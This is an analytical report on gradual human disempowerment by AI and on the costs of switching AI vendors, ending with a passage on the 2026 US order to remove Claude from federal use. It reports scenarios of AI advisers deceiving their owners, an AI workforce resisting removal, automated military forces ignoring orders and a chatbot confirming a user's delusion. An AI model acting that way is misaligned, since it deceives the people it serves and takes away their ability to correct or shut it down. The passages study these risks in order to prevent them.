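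He does not think all such processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal to use market-like competition to find good ways of regulating AI. As remedies, he recommends reducing the competitive pressure and giving each AI system strong preferences against pushing people aside.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this view. It argues that people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with human wishes partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. These systems also need human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they make no effort to use it. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence may matter more than deliberate action, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

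In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labour makes up about 60%. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have money mainly because businesses need their work. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to produce things for people who live on wages.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need encouraged states to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders. Culture depends on people too, since ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human communities to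 carry it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, so the usual economic figures can still look good. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

This account of history is too simple in one respect. Slave owners depended heavily on the labour of the people they enslaved, yet those people had very little influence. As Emerson held, dependence gives power only to someone who can withhold what the other party needs. The argument therefore works best for workers who are free to strike or resign.

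Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence about states comes from rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or similar income. These states need little tax from their citizens, who then take less part in politics, and they can use the oil income to keep elites and the army loyal. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their citizens have little say in government but many of them live comfortably. Norway has remained a democracy despite its great oil wealth, but it was one long before it found oil. Countries that are already democratic when AI income arrives may therefore do better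 than the comparison suggests.

### A loop through the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one system weakens people in the others, so the state may not protect those whom the economy no longer needs. An invented country shows how this could happen.

A hypothetical country collects £100 billion a year in tax, £70 billion of it from wages and £30 billion from company profits. Companies start replacing workers with AI because it is cheaper. Some years later, wages bring in £20 billion and profits bring in £80 billion, mostly from companies that run on AI. A four-week general strike would once have cost the treasury about £5.4 billion in wage taxes. It would now cost about £1.5 billion, and most production would continue.

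Ministers now worry less about workers than about companies moving abroad. When the companies lobby for fewer limits on replacing staff, ministers agree. The companies also spend some of their profits on advertising and media. Kulveit and colleagues note that firms investing heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites. Voters get used to automated services and hear less from people who object to them, so few protest when the rules change. Employers then replace more workers, revenue from wages falls again, and workers are in a weaker position when the cycle repeats.

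Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income might prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would shift the burden from the economy to the state. People who used to fund the government would live on its payments, so the government would have more power over them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends introducing a tax on AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a government that depended on this tax would have a reason to encourage as much AI use as possible.

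A loop that reinforces itself need not continue until everyone has lost their job. Suppose companies first replace 10% of workers, and each percentage point weakens the rules enough to allow another half point. The next rounds add 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total approaches 20%. If each point allowed another 0.9 points, the total would approach 100%. In general, if k is less than 1,

total = d / (1 − k)

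where d is the first displacement and k is the further displacement that each point allows. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that k is above zero, but they don't estimate it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they treat people as onlookers and leave out organised resistance, which new machinery has often provoked. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ, so he doubts that disempowerment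 would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

Resistance would lower k, perhaps a great deal. The machine breakers are weak evidence of this, since Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would organise, but they expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't, and AI surveillance to make protest harder. The writers' strike supports Jedlička's argument better, because studios still needed writers. Workers who resist early can use the bargaining power they still have. But Jedlička also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it, which would raise k.

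### Four claimed differences from earlier technologies

The case for a new kind of power depends on AI differing in an important way from keyboards, railways and ordinary software. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that AI can replace judgement as well as effort. A person with a calculator still has to know when to use it and what the answer means, but AI systems increasingly handle both. The insurer's service exercises judgement when it decides which claims look like fraud. But lenders have used credit scores to judge borrowers for decades, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms already make some decisions about trading and logistics.

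It matters more whether anyone can still tell good judgement from bad. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use a chatbot, points out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. People who have GPS can safely forget how to navigate by the stars. But losing a skill does disempower people if they need it to see their situation accurately or act on their values. By year three, nobody at the insurer could say with much confidence whether the scores were any good, so the insurer had lost a skill it needed.

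Unlike a typewriter, AI could also replace the people who would decide whether to remove it. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared delegating to AI on a large scale to hiring 100 billion employees. He said that eventually nobody could undo it, because people would have no other way to get the work done and the AI workforce could stop them. This assumes that the AI workforce would try to stay in place, so it belongs with his argument about systems that seek influence.

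A weaker version doesn't need that assumption. Suppose the insurer uses another AI service to compare suppliers, and it ranks them by their record on the insurer's own claims. Only the current triage service has such a record, so it ranks first every year, and a manager who has never worked in claims approves the renewal. Human departments also resist closure, often more strongly, but a board can usually ask someone outside the department for advice. If AI services gather the evidence, compare the options and write the board's papers, the directors can still cancel the contract, but they have no independent way of telling whether they should. Earlier technologies offer little precedent for this. The insurer is still some way from this position because its directors can ask a consultant.

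Another claim is that AI can take over many functions at once. Electricity and computers also spread to almost every kind of work, but people who lost one job to a machine could usually move to another that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may compete for the new jobs as well. Automating many functions also makes emergencies harder to handle. An insurer that has automated triage can borrow experienced staff from its fraud department in an emergency, unless it has automated fraud investigation too. So far, at least some AI use is quite concentrated. In December 2025, software development accounted for about 40% of the consumer conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

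Finally, a service can change after its users adopt it, without any new decision from them, as when the insurer's vendor merged two category codes. This already happens with ordinary online software. But an AI vendor may not know exactly what it has changed, because a new model can score the same claim differently for reasons nobody specified.

There is some suggestive evidence of such changes. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that the models caused the rise, because the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed.

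Kulveit and colleagues describe an odder case, in which a chatbot's behaviour spread to another vendor's model. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted so many of its conversations online that they became part of the text used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. Vendors now usually adjust their products to prevent this, but a customer who changed vendors to escape some unwanted behaviour might still find it in the new service.

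### If AI served its users faithfully

Christiano was describing what might happen if researchers failed to make AI systems that try to do what their users want. In his story, investors own profitable companies but depend on advisers who deceive them about what their money achieves. If researchers succeeded, faithful advisers would tell the investors the truth, and much of the story would no longer apply.

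Faithful AI would also change the Production Web. A fully automated company that served its shareholders could trade as quickly as any other and spend the proceeds as they wished. It seems unlikely to knowingly use up its shareholders' drinking water unless competition forced it to.

Kulveit and colleagues think that competition might do that even if every AI system followed its instructions. Ten countries might each ask a faithful system whether to automate their armies, and each system might honestly answer yes, because the other nine countries probably will. Faithful service also does little for people who have nothing to bargain with. A former triage clerk with no shares may have an AI assistant as loyal as a shareholder's, but no employer needs him, while the shareholder keeps her influence because she still owns something.

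But faithful systems could also help the ten countries negotiate a treaty and check that everyone kept to it, rather than only advising each country on how to respond to the others. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with better tools for collective bargaining. Faithful AI might therefore preserve most people's influence if ownership were widespread and they could reach such agreements before competition made them too difficult. It would help much less if a few people owned nearly everything.

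### Who holds the power

Another objection is that any new power belongs to the companies that make and own AI, and that talk of powerful systems distracts from those companies. Jedlička writes that seven large technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from investors and government agencies. In the insurer's case, the vendor, not the triage service, decided to merge the storm and flood codes.

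Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI might concentrate power in a small group of people, but they think people might also hand a great deal of power to AI systems. AI may work too quickly and on too large a scale for its owners to supervise it. Christiano similarly describes military leaders who issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. He discusses this alongside systems that seek influence, but the leaders could be just as helpless if their forces were simply too complicated for anyone to redirect.

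Kulveit and colleagues also cite an essay by Millidge, who argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong position at the start. The example shows that new owners can displace old ones, but it does not show that AI systems can displace owners altogether.

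One way to settle a particular case is to ask who could change what the service does, and at what cost. The insurer's vendor could restore the old category codes with another update, while the insurer would have to spend £600,000 to change vendors. The vendor therefore has the power, and it looks like ordinary market power. The answer would be different if the vendor had also let its engineers go and relied on AI to maintain the service, because it might be no more able to change it than the insurer was.

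Whether the vendor or the software is in control makes little immediate difference to the insurer, which can't sort its own claims in either case. It matters much more to a regulator, because a fine can change how a vendor's managers behave but achieves little if they can't control the service.

### Markets and bureaucracies before AI

Large institutions escaped the control of individuals long before AI. A government department can outlast everyone who works in it, pursue a target that no longer makes sense, and survive several attempts to abolish it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped Critch with the concept of agent-agnostic processes, explains them through the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. These questions are familiar to economists and sociologists, so the concept by itself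 does not show that AI brings a new kind of power.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that all these institutions have needed people. Clerks can apply a cruel rule leniently, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that fails to meet basic needs eventually collapses. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions full of people have committed terrible crimes, and claim only that the need for people limited how much harm they could do. If AI removed that limit, bureaucracies would have a power they have never had, even if they behaved much as they do now. The insurer has not reached that point, because it still employs people outside triage, and any of them can object when the software treats a customer badly.

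### Measuring disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking whether any of this is happening by measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. When they published their paper in January 2025, labour's share of American output had been around 60% for over a century, so that figure did not yet show the fall in wages that starts the loop.

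Researchers still disagree about what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, and dependence doesn't necessarily lead to that. By this standard, the insurer depends heavily on AI but isn't permanently disempowered, as long as it could rebuild its triage team.

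Sharma and colleagues have tried to measure disempowerment in real use, though only for individuals. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. They used AI models to screen 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could have any of these effects. On a test set, more than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

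The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, for instance when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that he was being followed. The problem appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such exchanges. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

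Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they had acted on Claude's advice in ways they appeared to regret. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since many people never return to report a regret.

Users also rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average. If that is typical, customer satisfaction will be a poor guide to whether a service leaves people in control. Anthropic, where two of the study's four authors worked when they wrote it, emphasises that Claude's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

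Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two papers. Before AI replaces people entirely, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If those teams' work reflects distorted beliefs or values, then more of the economy will too, even though people still appear to be doing the work. Sharma and colleagues can't tell from their data whether this is happening, because they sampled only consumer conversations and filtered out purely technical uses. A company's use of Claude to sort insurance claims, for example, would not appear in the results.

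## How costly it is to replace one AI service with another

The work needed to replace an AI model varies with how the customer uses it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired the models that the projects used. The typical repair added six lines of code where a program only sent written instructions to a model, but nearly 700 where the developers had fine-tuned the model by training it further on their own examples.

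These figures probably understate the work of changing vendors, because most projects moved to a newer model from the same company and lines of code don't include time spent on testing. The gap between simple and complicated programs is also uncertain. Two people checked a sample of 300 code changes and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Among those, simple programs typically needed 7 new lines, and more complicated ones needed between 224 and 411.

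### Where the costs arise

The programming interface is the format in which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Formats differ between vendors, but routing software can translate between them. The insurer's programs would send every claim to the router, which would pass it on in the chosen vendor's format. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that three use LiteLLM, a router that supports more than 100 models.

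Developers still have to write the code that translates requests for different AI services. The developers of Pi, a coding agent that works with 35 providers, maintain nine request formats and about 20 settings for the quirks of particular models. OpenCode, another agent, uses an outside company's software for the basic connection but still has about 1,400 lines of adjustments for different vendors. Customers who use such software don't have to repeat this work.

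Information can also be lost when a gateway translates between AI services. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested AI systems that extract data from technical datasheets, reports six failures from using one LiteLLM gateway with several providers. One was obvious because the gateway turned a PDF into a malformed image and the company hosting GPT-5.1 rejected every request. Another was easy to miss because the agent finished its work and passed the accuracy check, even though the gateway had discarded the record of its reasoning without reporting an error. An insurer that kept such records to explain refused claims might not notice they were missing until a customer complained.

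A common interface does not remove the need to rewrite prompts, which may work well with one model and badly with another. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how developers moved an application called Tursio from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. GPT-4 had worked with loose instructions, inferring what they implied. GPT-4.1 needed more structure, and prompts grew from a few lines to a page. Staying with one vendor therefore does not avoid the work of rewriting prompts.

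*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Rewriting the prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with automatic tools, produced no version that was clearly better than the original. The original prompt carried over well, possibly because it already told the model to answer only from the sources supplied and to follow a fixed format.

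Verint still had to find out which replacement was good enough. Its staff started with eleven models that had passed the company's vetting. Two could not reliably produce the required format, three showed no convincing improvement in accuracy, and one was too slow. Three people also judged 146 answers by hand to check how far the company could trust its automatic scoring. Verint chose two replacements because the cheapest of the remaining models could not process files. Casey and colleagues expected the new arrangement to be faster, cheaper and at least as accurate as the old one.

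The company has more than a dozen products that use language models, and it faces such a change about once a year. It can reuse some of the testing work, and so could the insurer if its tests checked whether each claim went to the right department. Tests that compare a new model's wording with the old model's would need rewriting. Only 4.5% of the code changes in Kim's data have descriptions that mention a set of tests. Many developers may therefore be replacing models without checking the results systematically, though some may test without saying so.

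A service's memory is the information it stores about a customer for later use. If the memory consists of written notes, the customer may be able to copy them into another service. But some systems store what they have learned about a customer as a list of numbers that only one model can use. *Don't Start Over* (2026) proposes training a small program to convert these numbers into ones the new model can use. This requires access to the new model's internal workings, which vendors of closed models rarely give.

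Fine-tuning creates a similar difficulty. The insurer could keep the 50,000 old claims it used to train a vendor's model, but it would have to pay to train another vendor's model on them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* that companies now fine-tune less because better models often do as well with a good prompt, which is easier to move.

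Agents, which carry out several steps and use other software, make switching harder. One executive told Wang and colleagues that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI", and that changing models could take a lot of engineering time. A small difference between models matters more when each step depends on the last. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step job without a mistake about 90% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to about 74%.

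A standard called the Model Context Protocol lets different models use the same connections to databases and other tools. With it, the insurer would not have to rebuild the link between an agent and its claims database. It would still have to give the new agent passwords, decide which records it may change, and test whether it uses the database sensibly. The software that runs the agent may also differ. *SkVM* (2026) notes that some of these programs let an agent start several helpers at once while others make it work through tasks in order, so instructions that suit one program may not work in another.

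Technical standards don't remove the need for security approval when a company switches AI vendors. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* points out that each new vendor needs its own security review and an agreement on how long it keeps data, where it stores them and whether it may train on them. Verint ruled out many models during vetting, before testing their answers, because of concerns about bias, licensing or the cost of keeping data in the right country.

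Finally, people learn what a model tends to get wrong. The insurer's inspectors may know that the triage service underrates water damage beneath floors, and visit those houses early whatever the score. A rival could make fewer mistakes overall, but inspectors could still miss them because they would be in different places. On Verint's test questions, for example, Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer about 12% of the time and its main replacement about 3%. Staff used to frequent refusals would have to learn when to distrust the replacement's answers.

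### When moving pays

Suppose the insurer has since given its vendor more work. AI agents now ask customers for missing documents, draft letters and update claim files, and moving everything to a rival would cost £2.0 million instead of £600,000. The rival would save the insurer £1.0 million a year, so the move would pay for itself after two years. But if the insurer expects its current vendor to catch up in six months, moving would save only £0.5 million and lose £1.5 million overall, so the insurer stays even if everyone agrees that the rival is better today.

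Rapid progress in AI gives customers more reasons to switch services but less time to recover the cost of switching. This problem is probably common if, as the OECD found, developers hold a leading position for only a few months.

This invented breakdown of the £2.0 million shows how much the insurer could save by preparing:

| Source of cost | No preparation | Routing software only | Second vendor kept ready |
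|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming interface | £200,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Prompts and tests | £600,000 | £600,000 | £150,000 |
| Memory and fine-tuning | £300,000 | £300,000 | £150,000 |
| Agents and tools | £500,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| Security approval | £200,000 | £200,000 | £0 |
| Staff learning new errors | £200,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 |
| Total | £2,000,000 | £1,700,000 | £500,000 |

Routing software alone reduces the cost to £1.7 million, which would still take about 20 months to recover. To bring the cost down to £0.5 million, the insurer has to use the router regularly. It might send a second vendor a sample of claims every week, keep prompts that work with both vendors, and finish the security review in advance.

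The insurer would recover the cost of a £0.5 million move in six months, so it would gain only if the rival's lead lasted longer than that. If the lead lasted a year, a prepared insurer would gain £0.5 million by moving and an unprepared one would lose £1.0 million, so the move would make financial sense only for the prepared insurer.

Keeping a second vendor ready also costs money. If the insurer spent £300,000 a year on this, in five years it would have spent the £1.5 million that it could save on one move. For the expense to be worthwhile, it would have to move more than once every five years, or use its ability to leave to get a lower price.

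Staying with a vendor also costs money when it retires a model. Kim cites reports that models now last 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Suppose the insurer had to spend £1.2 million adapting its agents and tests to its current vendor's next model. If it was unprepared, it would then pay only £0.8 million more to leave than to stay, and would recover the difference in less than ten months. Changing vendors may therefore cost least during a forced upgrade.

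The yearly saving from switching is easy to overestimate. Vendors usually charge by the token, a small piece of text, but models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 at $15 per million tokens of output, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that running the same evaluations cost only 29% less with Kimi K3, which wrote about twice as much as a typical model.

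### How often companies switch

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites surveys in which only 11% of teams changed AI provider in a year, while the share of large companies using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. Its author concludes that companies add vendors but rarely replace them. That may well be right, but the figures come from separate surveys by investors in competing AI companies.

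The 11% comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Between 30 June and 10 July 2025, it surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had not changed models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* appears to attribute the figure to a later Menlo survey of about 500 people. Even if Menlo had sampled the 150 at random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 17%.

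The rise from 68% to 81% comes from Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI. An outside company surveyed 100 senior executives for the report, which says they were not a random sample and may come from companies unusually advanced in using AI. If this survey and the earlier one had both been random samples of 100, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 percentage points. The figures also include models that companies were only testing, so a company with one model in use and two on trial would count.

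In each survey, the leading company was one that the survey's publisher had invested in. Menlo Ventures reported that Anthropic had 32% of business usage and OpenAI 25%, while Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey found OpenAI's models in production at 78% of companies and Anthropic's at 44%. Both results could be true, because Menlo measured the amount of use, while Wang and colleagues counted companies. Menlo calls switching "relatively easy, but increasingly rare". It has a reason to portray switching as easy, because it has also invested in OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many vendors' models.

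Kim's data come from code changes in public projects, not from what executives say. Of 2,236 changes that named a replacement for a retired model, about 8% moved to another vendor, and a further 16% added a second vendor alongside the first. The share that moved was about the same whether or not the developers reported that something had broken. Public projects may differ from large companies, but Kim's 8% is close to Menlo's 11%, which makes it less likely that Menlo's figure is an accident of its small sample.

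AI companies can lose market share without any customer moving existing work to a competitor, so a falling share doesn't by itself show that switching is easy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of the tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026 to 23% in July. Over the same period, use of those models nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while use of all other models grew from 2.9 to 44.8 trillion. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), which used earlier OpenRouter data, found that some new models mainly attracted new users, while others took use from competing models.

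Prices on OpenRouter are also hard to interpret. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of its tokens, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* interprets customers' willingness to pay more as a sign of switching costs and a preference for reliability. *State of AI* (2026), a study made with OpenRouter, emphasises quality and finds that demand responds little to price overall. OpenRouter lets customers reach different models through one interface, so the effort of changing interfaces can't explain much of the premium. Customers could be paying for better answers, for a vendor they trust, or to avoid rewriting their prompts.

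*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a July 2026 CNBC report that Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. This example shows that a business built on one vendor's model can leave, but not what the move cost or whether the product got worse. Lindy also presumably employs people who know how to test models, which the insurer may not.

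Individuals can switch more easily. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through Reddit forums about technology. Of the 170 people in their main sample of 237 who gave complete information about the chatbots they used, 82% had used at least two in the past six months and 53% at least three. Awan and colleagues conclude from this that switching costs are negligible, which is plausible for someone who can ask the same question in another browser tab, but they did not measure the costs. People who visit technology forums are also more likely than most to try several chatbots.

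A survey asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would choose a cheaper one and 20% would switch to a competitor. The remaining 14%, or ten people, said they would stop using AI tools. If they meant it, they depended little on ChatGPT or on AI in general, but it is easier to say this in a survey than to do it.

### What low switching means

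A customer may stay with a vendor because leaving costs too much, because it likes the service, or because it has sent its new work elsewhere. A customer that prefers its current vendor might stay even if leaving were free.

Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. A vendor's share can fall this much even if no customers leave. Suppose a market grows from 100 units of work to 300, and a vendor that had 50 keeps them all but wins only 25 of the 200 new ones. It now has 75 of the 300 units, or 25%. New customers in this market had a real choice, but the old ones might still have found it very expensive to leave.

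Kim found that broken software did not make developers more likely to change vendors. This could be a sign of lock-in, or it could mean that the vendor's next model was better and took only a few lines of code to install. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey is similarly ambiguous. They report that many companies still use older OpenAI models that "work well enough", and that switching costs are rising. But a company content with an old model may not want to switch even if switching were easy.

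Satisfaction may come from familiarity. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. People may grow used to the first chatbot they learn, or those who started elsewhere may know of one they like better. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

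More useful evidence would come from customers who had tested a rival and preferred it. If most of them stayed and said switching was too expensive, that would be lock-in. Researchers could also study what happens when switching gets cheaper. If many customers then left even though prices and quality had not changed, the cost of switching had kept them from leaving earlier.

Companies that use several vendors often give each one different work. The legal software company Harvey started with only OpenAI's models. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Harvey added Anthropic's and Google's after its own tests showed that different models were best at different legal tasks. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues also found that companies use several models mainly because each is good at something different. An insurer that used one vendor for triage, another for letters and a third for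 translation would count towards the 81%, but could move its triage to another vendor no more easily than if it used only one.

To test whether a second vendor could take over triage, the insurer could send 5% of its claims, or 20,000 a year, to both vendors and compare the results. That should reveal most common kinds of error, but it would not show whether the second vendor could handle a sudden increase in work. Moonshot, for example, had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

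### Making it cheaper to leave

Routing software is the easiest remedy to install. In Kim's data, developers who added a router while replacing a retired model typically wrote 164 lines of code. Only about 3% of the code changes were in projects that already had a router. Kim says a router makes the later repair smaller, but projects that already had one typically added 20 lines, compared with 8 in projects without one. The projects with routers were probably more complicated to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that routers add work, and it can't show how much work they save.

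A router can also tie the customer to its maker, especially if the customer relies on features that other routers lack. The same is true of the tools model vendors sell alongside their models. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, warn that bundling such tools can create lock-in.

Customers can best protect the memory a service builds up by keeping their own copy. The insurer could store its prompts, its staff's corrections and the correct category for each old claim in ordinary files, and send a vendor only what it needed. Exporting a chatbot's notes about a user would also help. A new chatbot could read that Mrs Patel prefers letters to phone calls, but might not act on this as the old one did. Exporting notes also can't transfer anything the old vendor learned by adjusting its model.

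A contract can deal with some problems that software can't. The insurer might negotiate a year's notice before the vendor retires a model, a fixed price for help with moving, and a period in which it can run both services. Notice seems particularly useful, since developers in Kim's study were much less likely to miss the shutdown date when they had a year to prepare than when they had two months. The insurer would also have to practise switching, because a plan to move to another vendor is of little use if that vendor's service has never been tried on insurance claims.

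Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support their critical or important functions. These firms must plan how to transfer the work to another provider or bring it back in-house.

The EU Data Act's rules on switching providers took effect on 12 September 2025. They cover "data processing services", which means on-demand access to shared computing resources that can grow or shrink with the customer's needs. The Act does not name AI services, but the definition includes software that a vendor runs for its customers over the internet, so most hosted AI services probably fall within it. A model that a customer runs on its own computers would not.

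Under the Act, vendors can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to leave. The vendor then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. It must also support the customer's exit strategy and keep the data available for at least another 30 days. Until 12 January 2027, vendors may charge for switching, but no more than the switch costs them. After that, they may not charge for switching, but they can still impose penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

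The Act helps the insurer less if it wants to use two vendors at once. After January 2027, the insurer could leave a vendor without a transfer charge, but a vendor may still pass on the cost of transferring data to a service that the customer uses in parallel. The insurer might therefore have to pay transfer charges to keep a second vendor ready.

The Act also reduces some switching costs more than others. Vendors of hosted software must provide open interfaces free of charge and let customers export their inputs and results. That should cover the insurer's claim files, scores and probably its prompts. But vendors can withhold trade secrets and material protected by their intellectual property rights, so the insurer probably could not demand a copy of a fine-tuned model. The Act also doesn't require a rival's model to give the same answers, and it doesn't pay for the insurer's tests and security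 review. In the invented breakdown, those two sources of cost, together with staff learning the new model's errors, account for up to £1.0 million of the £2.0 million.

Services built mainly to one customer's specifications are exempt from some of these duties, including the limits on switching charges. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed broader exemptions for many customised services under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025.

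The Act also protects a customer that wants to move the work to its own computers. The insurer could use the Act to recover years of claim files and scores, but not the ability to sort new claims.

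## What happened when AI services were withdrawn

Between August 2025 and October 2026, three groups of users had to give up an AI service, at least for a time. American military leaders ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and US export controls interrupted Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. These withdrawals should have shown whether any of the services had become impossible to remove, which is hard to learn from companies that stay with their vendor.

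### The order to remove Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software can choose and strike a target by itself.

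That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

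Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products at once, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that needed a phase-out six months. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep supplying Claude for no more than six months while his department moved to another service, which made the deadline 27 August. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told every unit to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a few days past that deadline.

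Several civilian agencies needed much less time. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department said it would disable Claude, and managers told staff to find out what depended on it. The court's record shows how fast these agencies cut off access, but not how much work they lost or what their staff used instead. Removing Claude this quickly is easiest where people mostly use it as a chatbot and have built little software on it.

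### What the military had built on Claude

In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report that Air Force Times carried. Claude was the first AI model the military had approved for its classified networks. Staff used it to search large bodies of data, and many wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some had also built agents to sift data, and would lose those agents if they switched services.

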